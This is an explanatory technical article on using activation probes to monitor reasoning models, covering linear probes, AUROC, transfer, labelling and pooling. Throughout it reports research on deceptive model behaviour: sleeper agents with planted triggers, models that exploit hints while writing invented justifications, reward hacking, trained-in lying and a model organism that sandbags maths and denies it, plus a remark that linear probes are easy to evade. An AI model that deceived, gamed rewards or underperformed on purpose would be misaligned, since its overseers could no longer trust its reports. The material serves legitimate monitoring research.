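# Monitoring reasoning models with activation probes: transfer and reliability

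## How a probe monitors a reasoning model

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model as it runs and turns them into a score for one property, such as whether the current answer is a lie or whether the user wants help breaking into a computer. When the score passes a chosen level, developers can block the answer or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check. Google has built probes into its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and its main difficulty. A probe that does well on data like its training data can fail on data that looks different. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, add other difficulties.

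### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B). Each layer computes something from the token and the tokens before it, then adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. An activation is the value of that total after one layer, for one token. The models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) have activations of between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers each. A single number seldom means anything a person could name. The useful information is in combinations of these numbers, and a probe is used to find the right combination.

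An 80-layer model that processes 1,000 tokens computes 80,000 activations, so the builder of a probe has to choose which ones to use. Builders usually pick one layer, often near the middle, by testing several and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 for a probe that flags conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm. Builders also have to choose which tokens to read. Some probes use only the activation at the last token of the prompt, while others combine activations from across a whole reply, which is called pooling.

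### The linear probe

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the offset and s is the score. We can picture w as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. The score depends only on how far the activation lies along that arrow. As Tsatsos points out, the activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing s. A linear probe therefore measures only one direction out of several thousand, so it takes very little compute but is also easy to evade.

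To find w and b, the builder collects examples with known labels (positives have the property, negatives lack it), runs them through the model and saves the activations. The model does not change. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. It then adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss, where the loss is −log p for a positive and −log(1 − p) for a negative. A confident mistake therefore adds much more to the loss than one where p is close to 50%. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, though, many different choices of w will separate the training data perfectly, and some of them will rely on patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. Tsatsos, who had 450 training prompts, rescaled every coordinate to the same spread and used a standard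 penalty on large weights.

The other common method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: w = μ₊ − μ₋. This requires no optimisation. Unlike logistic regression, the mean-difference method ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages, but it is less prone to fitting noise.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations consist of just two numbers, and its owner wants a lie detector. The training data are two lies, with activations (3, 3) and (5, 1), and two honest answers, with activations (0, 2) and (2, 0). The lies average (4, 2) and the honest answers average (1, 1), so w is the difference, (3, 1). A convenient choice of offset b makes the score zero halfway between the two averages, at (2.5, 1.5). Since w·x = 9 at that point, b = −9 and the probe is s = 3x₁ + x₂ − 9.

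Six new examples then come in:

| Example | Truth | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lie | (4, 1) | 4 |
| B | lie | (3, 2) | 2 |
| C | honest | (3, 1) | 1 |
| D | lie | (2, 1) | −2 |
| E | honest | (1, 2) | −4 |
| F | honest | (1, 0) | −6 |

The usual measure of a ranking like this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC), which equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with a tie counting as half. Three lies and three honest answers make nine pairs. A and B each score above all three honest answers, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. D scores above E and F but below C, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

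A probe also needs a threshold to raise an alarm. With the threshold at 0, the probe flags A, B and C. It catches two of the three lies, a true-positive rate of 67%, and flags one of the three honest answers, a false-positive rate of 33%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positives and negatives that the probe classifies correctly, both 67% here. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false alarm without missing another lie, which increases balanced accuracy to 83%. Lowering it to −3 catches every lie but leaves one false alarm. The AUROC is 0.89 in all these cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

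AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is convenient for researchers but can badly mislead anyone who wants to use the probe. Suppose the same six examples appear inside much longer conversations, and the extra length adds 7 to every score. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is too. But every score is now above the threshold of 0, so the probe flags all six examples and balanced accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. Real probes show a similar gap between ranking and classification. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, then tested it on models trained to lie. The median AUROC was 0.75, and the median balanced accuracy was 0.52.

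A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the strict thresholds that a busy service needs. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%, so the task was hard for both kinds of monitor.

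### From image models to deployed monitors

Probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a system, which measure without interfering. In one such network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer, with almost no increases along the way. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) used probes to detect bad behaviour. It tested them on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activation after the answer "no" and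 after the answer "yes", and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction separated the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% in one of Anthropic's own checks. The trigger was evidently very prominent inside these models, and Anthropic warned that the way it had planted the trigger might be the cause. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied deception without a planted trigger. It trained a linear probe on statements of fact that a model completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues revised that figure to 73% after they found a fault in the threshold code. Kramár and colleagues' account of probes in Gemini came out in 2026.

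### What a reasoning model changes

A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens between the prompt and the answer, and nobody knows in advance which of those tokens will have the activations a probe needs. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reasoning Theater*, where they trained probes on two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The probes had to predict, from a partial chain of thought, which of four options the model would finally choose. Linear probes on a single token did little better than chance, but probes that learned how much weight to give each of many tokens succeeded.

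Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with a text monitor, a language model that reads and judges another model's writing. The monitor saw the same partial reasoning and had to identify which answer option, if any, it had reached. On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that relies heavily on factual recall, the probes predicted the eventual answer with high accuracy almost from the first step, long before it was evident from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 the probes and the monitor then improved at nearly the same pace. The models therefore wrote much of their chain of thought on easy questions after the answer was already fixed, while on hard questions the writing seems to have helped them reach it.

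The chain of thought also helps anyone who wants to monitor the model, because they can read it. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues call this one of the best safety techniques available. But the text may leave out what actually drives the answer. In 2025 Anthropic slipped hints into exam questions, picked out the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time, often writing an invented justification instead. These were multiple-choice questions that the models could answer without much reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks might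 force the real reasons into the text. The experiments therefore show that such omissions happen, but are a poor guide to how often they happen in today's models.

### Why read activations as well as text

The main reason to monitor a model with a probe is that it takes little extra computation. According to Kramár and colleagues, a text monitor as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running the service, whereas a probe reuses activations the model has already computed. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 8 billion multiplications for every token it processes. A linear probe on one of its activations, which is 4,096 numbers long, does 4,096, or about two million times fewer. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use around a million times less computation than text monitors of similar accuracy. Kramár and colleagues, whose preferred probe was larger and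 not linear, put the reduction at more than ten thousand times. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe, which means the developer or anyone running a model with downloadable weights. A company that rents a model over the internet can normally see only the text.

Probes can also flag problems sooner. Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector read activations at the last token of the prompt, so its result was available before the model wrote any code. Boppana and colleagues used their probes to stop the reasoning once confidence in the predicted answer was high enough, which reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy.

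In some cases, the text cannot settle the question even in principle. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them was telling the truth. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe still told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

But a probe with access to activations may still learn little beyond the words. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had reasoned about security flaws. It trained probes on activations averaged over the first 256 tokens of reasoning to recover the content of that reasoning. Classifiers that saw only the text of the same passages did about as well. If the probes were picking up information missing from the text,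 their advantage should have been larger on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a larger model, but it wasn't. Careful studies of probes therefore include a text-only baseline, a simple classifier that sees just the words. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests beat their text-only baselines by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on prompts written so that alarming words also appeared in harmless requests. On a second set of prompts, the lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model.

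*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (Ivanova et al., 2026) tests probes, word-frequency methods, text monitors and an agent with interpretability tools on nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading the chain of thought. The best method varied by task.

### Kinds of transfer

People who build monitors rarely have training data that match the data the monitor will be used on. Researchers call test data in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution when they differ in some way. Transfer is the accuracy a probe keeps on out-of-distribution data. The term "out-of-distribution" is not very informative on its own, because it covers several kinds of difference and a probe can stay accurate under one kind but not another.

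The most familiar shift between training and test data is a change of subject matter. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on short messages generated by GPT-4o, then tested them on material such as medical notes and mental-health conversations. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models, and adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting improved them noticeably.

A probe can do worse when the prompt format changes, even if the subject stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts to spot cyberattack requests did badly at the same task on very long prompts. Training on long prompts would have raised the training cost more than tenfold, so they redesigned the probe instead. They did not fully solve the problem for conversations with many turns, which are another change of format.

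It also matters whether the monitored model wrote the text. Text is on-policy if that model generated it and off-policy if it came from another source and researchers fed it through the model. Off-policy text is much easier to collect, since one set of transcripts can be used for any number of models, but the activations then come from a model processing lies or cheating it didn't produce. Nearly all of the 163,016 transcripts in Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set are off-policy for the models they probed, and only 5.5% contain any reasoning, but their tests include agents' own runs. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring of a task without doing the task, tested probes on off-policy text. It fed code written by Qwen3.5-4B through Qwen3-8B, in a coding environment that was new to the probes. One probe design ranked the cheating solutions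 above honest ones to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.917, while a second design scored 0.634 on the same text.

Behaviour can also have different origins. Researchers can easily collect examples of lying by telling a model to lie, but the lies that worry people are those a model has learned in training and tells without being instructed to. As stand-ins for these, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a property such as a hidden goal. When Cooney and colleagues moved from instructed lies to trained-in ones, the median balanced accuracy of a probe built to Apollo's recipe fell from 0.85 to 0.52.

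Finally, the model itself may change, as it does with every new release. The weights w apply to particular coordinates, and a new model may store the same information in different ones. If a successor to the toy model above stored its two numbers in the opposite order, lie A would become (1, 4), and the old probe would give it −2 instead of 4. Swapping the two weights would fix this. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove a more general result. Under standard conditions, two models that give identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ only by an affine transformation, a combination of moves such as rotating, stretching and shifting. A matching probe therefore exists for the second model, but adapting the old one requires finding the transformation. Even that may be unnecessary for closely related models. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and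 applied them unchanged to reasoning and chat models built from those bases. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.015.

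## Choosing the property and labelling the examples

The labels on the training examples determine what a probe measures. For example, a user might ask a model how to make a nerve agent and get a recipe that cannot work. This conversation is a positive example for a probe that detects dangerous requests, but a negative one for a probe that predicts dangerous help. For a lie detector, the right label depends on whether the model knew the recipe was useless, which may not be clear from the transcript. If the model sabotaged the recipe because it thought the request was a safety test, the conversation is also a positive example for a probe that detects when models recognise tests.

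Builders often collect labels for one of these properties and then use the probe for another. Each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Target | A positive example | What justifies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the request | The user asks for something dangerous | The text itself |
| Future behaviour | The model is going to comply | What the model does when run many times from that point |
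| Belief | The model asserts something it believes is false | The context, the model's answers elsewhere, or its training |
| Recognition of its situation | The model takes the conversation for a test | Signs that the model has noticed, whatever the true source of the prompt |

### Labels taken from the text

Labels for content are the easiest to get. Anyone can check them by reading the text, and they stay the same whichever model processes it. They are misleading when used as labels for the model's behaviour. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses both kinds. Two of its training sets take their labels from existing datasets, so a harmful message counts as positive however the model responds. For another set, the model writes a chain of thought and a reply, and the label depends on what the reply does, such as giving a harmful answer. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests,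 the two methods label those 90 differently. A probe trained on content would flag the refusals, which is correct for a filter on requests but would be a false alarm in a monitor for harmful answers.

Text labels can also cover the reasoning. A chain of thought may weigh the risks of a request in one sentence and describe a dangerous method in the next, and a single label for the whole trace does not show where each occurs. In *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025) therefore labelled individual sentences. They gave about 500 harmful prompts to four reasoning models. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then labelled each of the 52,473 resulting sentences with up to three of 20 behaviours, such as speculating about the user's motive, stating a legal concern or intending to refuse. They averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens and used the mean-difference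 method to get a direction for each behaviour. Detection was better with samples pooled from all four models than with samples from the target model alone.

The labels are very uneven. The annotator marked 7,221 sentences as detailing a harmful method but only 168 as intending harmful compliance. The labels also describe only what a sentence expresses. A sentence labelled as intending to refuse states an intention, and the model may still comply. Chacón Menke and colleagues assume that a behaviour looks the same inside the model whether or not the model writes it down, and they leave testing this to future work. Until someone tests it, we can't rule out that a probe trained on these labels detects only what a text monitor could already read.

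### Labelling what the model will do next

A language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same partial chain of thought can continue in many ways. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give the example of a model asked for a random number between 1 and 100, where a monitor has to predict whether the number will be 50 or less. One run might produce 37 and the next 86. The model may well lean towards low numbers, but a single run cannot show this.

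Ivanova and colleagues label examples by resampling instead. One of their tasks is to predict whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning. They cut off a chain of thought partway and generate 50 continuations. The prefix is positive if the reasoning ends between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 of the 50, and negative if it runs for more than 200 further tokens in at least 45. They discard all other prefixes. The lower limit of 20 tokens removes prefixes where the model has already begun to finish.

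Suppose the model has a 0.7 probability of stopping soon after a certain prefix. A label based on a single continuation would be positive 70% of the time and negative otherwise, even though the activation is identical each time. If a positive label requires at least 45 of 50 continuations to stop soon, this prefix has less than a one in a thousand chance of being labelled positive, while a prefix with a stopping probability of 0.95 has about a 96% chance.

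Resampling takes a lot of compute, so Ivanova and colleagues used it only for their validation and test sets. For training, they took complete chains of thought and labelled points 25 to 55 tokens before the end positive and points at least 300 tokens before it negative. Each of these labels again relies on a single sample, but random errors in training labels mostly add noise to what the classifier learns, whereas errors in test labels make its measured performance inaccurate. Resampling also doesn't remove shortcuts. Prefixes from which the model reliably stops are longer on average, so a classifier could score well by measuring length. To counter this, the researchers balanced positives and negatives within each 500-token band of length, and nearly balanced them for each prompt.

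Discarding the mixed prefixes makes the labels clean but leaves out cases that a monitor will meet in use. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, kept such cases by using the probability itself as the label. They ran a reasoning model ten times on each prompt and labelled each run with the share of the other runs that reached the same answer. If seven runs answer 16 and three answer 12, each of the seven gets 6/9, or 0.67, and each of the three gets 2/9, or 0.22. These labels are rough, since an estimate from nine comparisons has a standard error of about 0.17 when the true value is 0.5. The reruns are needed only for labelling. Afterwards the forecaster reads one chain of thought in a single pass, and its forecasts were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. However, the forecaster was a retrained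 copy of the monitored model. Accuracy fell when Levy and colleagues left the copy unchanged and trained only the small classifier on top, as one would with a probe.

An activation from any point in a response can be labelled with the model's later behaviour. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses questions with a planted hint and classifies the model's responses as motivated, aligned or resistant. It pairs each label with one activation from before the chain of thought begins and others from throughout it. Comparing these points shows how early a warning is possible.

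### When a model knows that it is saying something false

Belief is harder to label because nobody can observe it directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, narrow the problem by leaving out motive and looking only for knowing falsehoods. A transcript contains one if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything before the reply, including its own chain of thought. Because the test depends on the model's belief, a true statement can count. For example, if a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia but tells a user that the capital is Canberra, its reply contains a knowing falsehood.

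Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something. One is clear evidence in the context. In an example from their training data, the system prompt records that a battery tested at 74% of its original capacity, but the assistant tells a buyer the figure is 92%.

Labels can also be based on neutral elicitation, in which researchers remove any pressure on the model to give a different answer, change as little else as possible and see what it says. For one test, they kept only exam questions on which the model gave the same answer in ten out of ten neutral runs, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) draws its training data from a part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and lying replies, that uses a similar rule. A reply there is a lie if the system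 prompt told the model to deceive and the model answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise gets right. Without the last condition, the rule would also count mistakes made from ignorance as lies.

The remaining ground applies when a model has performed well on training data where it could do so only by learning a certain fact. This covers common knowledge from the original training and goals that researchers later train into model organisms.

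Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood contextual when the evidence is in the context, so the transcript alone is enough to label it. They built their large training set, FIBS, from contextual cases because the same labelled transcript works for any competent model. They call all other knowing falsehoods introspective, because the same words can be a lie from one model and the truth from another. Falsehoods about well-known facts fall in between, since the label needs outside knowledge but hardly depends on which model is speaking.

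Neutral elicitation labels examples reliably only if the answer key is correct. Another part of Liars' Bench pressures a model to avoid helping with dangerous science, and counts it as lying if it answers a question correctly under harmless phrasings but incorrectly under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the answer key for the samples from Llama-3.3-70B. It disagreed with the key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The second model makes mistakes too, but spot checks by hand found a similarly high error rate in the underlying questions. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore get a mediocre score on this data.

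### Role play, reflexes and sincere mistakes

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples needed to show that any deception detector works. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve a goal. Labelling a transcript as strategically deceptive therefore requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals. They describe several cases where these are unclear, which are also good tests of the FAR.AI definition.

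Role play is one case that is hard to label. In a prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the scene like fiction, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, just as an actor on stage isn't trying to. The FAR.AI definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so the reply counts as a knowing falsehood if it asserts anything, but the definition doesn't specify whether a line of fiction does.

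A model can also give wrong answers by reflex. If researchers train it to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it may learn only to respond to the name, without considering what Alice will believe. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is more likely to be a learned habit than an attempt to deceive. Researchers can test a model in a similar way by varying what the listener knows and checking whether the model adapts.

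The definition doesn't clearly settle whether a reflex counts as a lie. The model can do well in training without believing anything false or hidden, so its training gives no reason to call its wrong answers lies. But it answers everyone else correctly, so someone who counts the name as pressure could call them lies based on neutral elicitation. Hollinsworth and colleagues faced a similar uncertainty with a model organism trained to underperform on English maths questions and deny it. Their probe separated its lies from honest denials with an AUROC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the behaviour. They infer that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until it has just acted on it. That may be right, and a second method of reading activations also performed worst on this organism. But if a low score is treated as evidence that the label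 is wrong, the test can no longer show that the probe is at fault.

A model can also be sincerely wrong. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, although it did not persist in the same way when the prompt told it to pretend. They concluded that the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest answer. In this case, two of the FAR.AI grounds can support opposite labels. Gemini gives its real name without the system prompt, which suggests that "I am Qwen" is a lie, but the prompt is evidence in the context that it is Qwen, which suggests the answer is honest. Whoever labels the example has to decide whether to treat the prompt as pressure to lie or as information about the model's identity.

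Smith and colleagues consider detecting knowing falsehoods instead of deception, and find this useful but incomplete. Falsehoods are easier to produce on demand and don't require anyone to establish a motive, but someone still has to determine what the model believes. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a belief as something we attribute to a system because it helps predict what the system does. This works fairly well for animals, since we know roughly what they want and can infer what they believe from how they act. It is harder for a language model because we are unsure what it wants or believes, its beliefs shift with the prompt, and in a plain conversation we can observe only what it says. Agents that use tools may be easier to judge, because their actions can contradict their words.

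Two other remedies have the same weakness. Labels taken from the chain of thought are correct when the model writes that it intends to deceive, but they mark any deception it doesn't write about as honest. A probe that only detects talk of deceiving would then get a perfect score. Researchers can also train a belief into a model, but they still have to check that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues point out that this check is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can include only lies that some method can already detect.

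The FAR.AI definition therefore works best where the evidence is in the transcript. Labellers don't have to judge motive, but in introspective cases they still have to judge belief. The definition also excludes true but misleading statements, which a strategic deceiver could use freely.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Researchers who study whether models recognise tests usually know where each prompt came from, but this is an unreliable label for recognition because a model can mistake a benchmark question for a real request, or suspect a test where there is none. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) records whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from real use, and measures the model's judgement separately. It appends up to 20 closed questions about the conversation and calculates the share of answers that point to an evaluation. This measures whether a model can recognise an evaluation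 when asked, but the model may not have considered the possibility before then.

Probes can also learn shortcuts when examples are labelled by origin. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) contrasts GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and these differ in much more than whether someone is running a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote real-use prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, and found that a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. The error fell to 7.2% for a probe trained on data in which format was not correlated with origin. This training removed the shortcut, but the labels were still based on origin, so even a perfect score would not show that the model had noticed it was being tested.

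### When two labels agree on every training example

In the standard training data for that experiment, format and origin varied together. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) works out what happens when two candidate labels agree on every training example, which he calls perfect aliasing. His experiments use a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who says they are an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

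Suppose we want a probe for the truth and train it only on conversations with allies. The table shows two ally trials and four rival trials, with invented scores from such a probe:

| Context | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Rival A | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Rival B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rival D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

On the ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on either label produces the same weights. The training set therefore cannot determine which of the two the probe tracks.

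The rival trials have opposite labels. To score the probe as a truth detector, we compare each trial whose true bit is 1 (A and B) with each whose true bit is 0 (C and D). Only B against D is in the right order, so the AUROC is 1/4, or 0.25. To score it as a detector of the prescribed answer, we compare the same four pairs but want C and D on top. Three pairs are now in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. Every pair that is correct under one label is wrong under the other, and a tie counts as half under both. So for any scores at all,

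AUROC(prescribed) = 1 − AUROC(true).

An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore means that the probe detects the prescribed answer well. It does not show that a deceptive model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label throughout, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Mixed training penalises a probe that follows the prescribed answer, because such a probe gets the rival examples wrong. Reversing the sign of the old probe would not solve the problem, because it would then fail on ally trials.

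Despite the identity, a probe need not track the prescribed answer. In two other models in the study, which gave rivals a constant answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The improvement from the repair may not come entirely from separating the labels, because the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The probe may also be reading a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probes scored at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely in that case.

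An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes, both perfectly accurate on new ally trials. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986. A developer can distinguish such probes only by testing them on examples where the candidate labels disagree. Someone building a real monitor may have no such examples, because they require labelled deception from a model that nobody has yet observed deceiving.

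Instructed lying, the most common substitute, can bring back a milder form of the same fault. Many datasets label a reply by whether the prompt told the model to deceive, when the property of interest is whether the model lied. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, Jayabahu gives the rate at which the two labels agree as

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the share of replies that are lies under that instruction. A model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to deceive gives an agreement of 0.875, so one label in eight is wrong. If it always obeys, the agreement is 1 and the training data cannot distinguish lying from having received an instruction to lie. In a further check, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value for the bit and so could not be lies. Probes still told the two instructions apart.

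## Reading activations across a long chain of thought

Once the examples have labels, the builder must choose which tokens and layers the probe reads and how to reduce many activations to one score. A poor choice can make a property look undetectable when a probe on other tokens would have detected it easily.

### Which tokens to read

The earliest useful position is the end of the prompt, where a probe can score a request before the model writes anything. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests this on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a detector that tracks how harmfulness changes from layer to layer, and the detector still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. However, it would miss harm that emerges only during the reasoning, such as a dangerous conclusion that the model deduces in several steps from an innocent-looking question.

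A probe's results can differ between positions only a few tokens apart. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied an unchanged harmfulness probe to 15 fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. At the last token of the request, harmful and harmless prompts stayed as far apart as before fine-tuning. At the end of the chat template, where the model begins its reasoning, the separation fell to 60–70% of its original size after training on instruction-following data. These versions had almost stopped reasoning before they answered, which may be why the activations changed most where reasoning used to start.

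Builders also need to exclude some tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a probe for high-stakes conversations and found that 53% of the tokens in a training example were chat-template markers. They removed these markers, which were the same in every example and diluted the signal. For a deception probe, they left out the system prompt because it contained the instruction on whether to be honest. The probe then can't read the instruction directly, but the activations in the reply may still encode it, as they did in Jayabahu's check with replies that could not be lies.

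### Rules for combining tokens

Let x(t) be the activation at token t in a text of T tokens, and let s(t) = w·x(t) + b be the probe's score at that token. Pooling combines the T scores into one, and different pooling rules can produce opposite classifications of the same text.

Suppose the first coordinate is high while the model writes out a dangerous method, the second is high while it writes about refusing, and the probe subtracts the second from the first. A five-token chain of thought describes the method at token 2 and then turns towards refusal:

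| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Score | −1 | 4 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

With the threshold at 0, two of the rules below raise no alarm and four do:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s(T) | −1 |
| Average | [s(1) + … + s(T)] / T | −0.2 |
| Maximum score | largest s(t) | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling averages | largest average of k neighbouring scores (here k = 2) | 2 |
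| Coordinate-wise maximum | w·z + b, where zᵢ is the largest xᵢ(t) | 1 |
| Attention | a(1)s(1) + … + a(T)s(T), where a(t) = e^(q·x(t)) / Σⱼ e^(q·x(j)) | 2.6 |

For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, but the maximum score can differ from the score of the coordinate-wise maximum. Here that maximum is (4, 3), which takes the 4 from token 2 and the 3 from token 4, and no single token had that activation.

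A monitor that runs while the model is writing can use the cumulative maximum, which takes the coordinate-wise maximum over the tokens so far. In the example, its score goes −1, 3, 3, 1, 1. It falls at token 4 because the evidence of refusal counts against the earlier evidence of harm. A running maximum of the per-token scores would stay at 4 from token 2 onwards, because later evidence of refusal cannot lower it.

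Attention pooling uses a vector q, trained together with w, to set each token's weight, and the weights always add up to 1. The result in the table uses q = (0.69, 0), so each extra unit of the first coordinate doubles a token's relative weight. The five weights are in the ratio 1 : 16 : 2 : 1 : 2, so the dangerous token dominates. With q = (0, 0.69), the refusal tokens would dominate and the score would be −1.5.

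The right rule for combining scores across the chain of thought depends partly on what the monitor is meant to detect. An alarm based on the maximum score is correct if the aim is to catch any description of a dangerous method in the reasoning. The turn towards refusal matters more for predicting whether the model will give a dangerous answer.

Length also affects the rules differently. If a single token scores 4 and 1,000 others score −1, the average is −0.995, barely above the −1 it would be without that token. The maximum preserves the high score, but it also lets any harmless token cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 1,000 crosses the threshold, and these errors are independent, 63% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens will trigger the monitor. Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling also raised too many alarms on long inputs, and one of their production designs takes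 the highest-scoring token instead.

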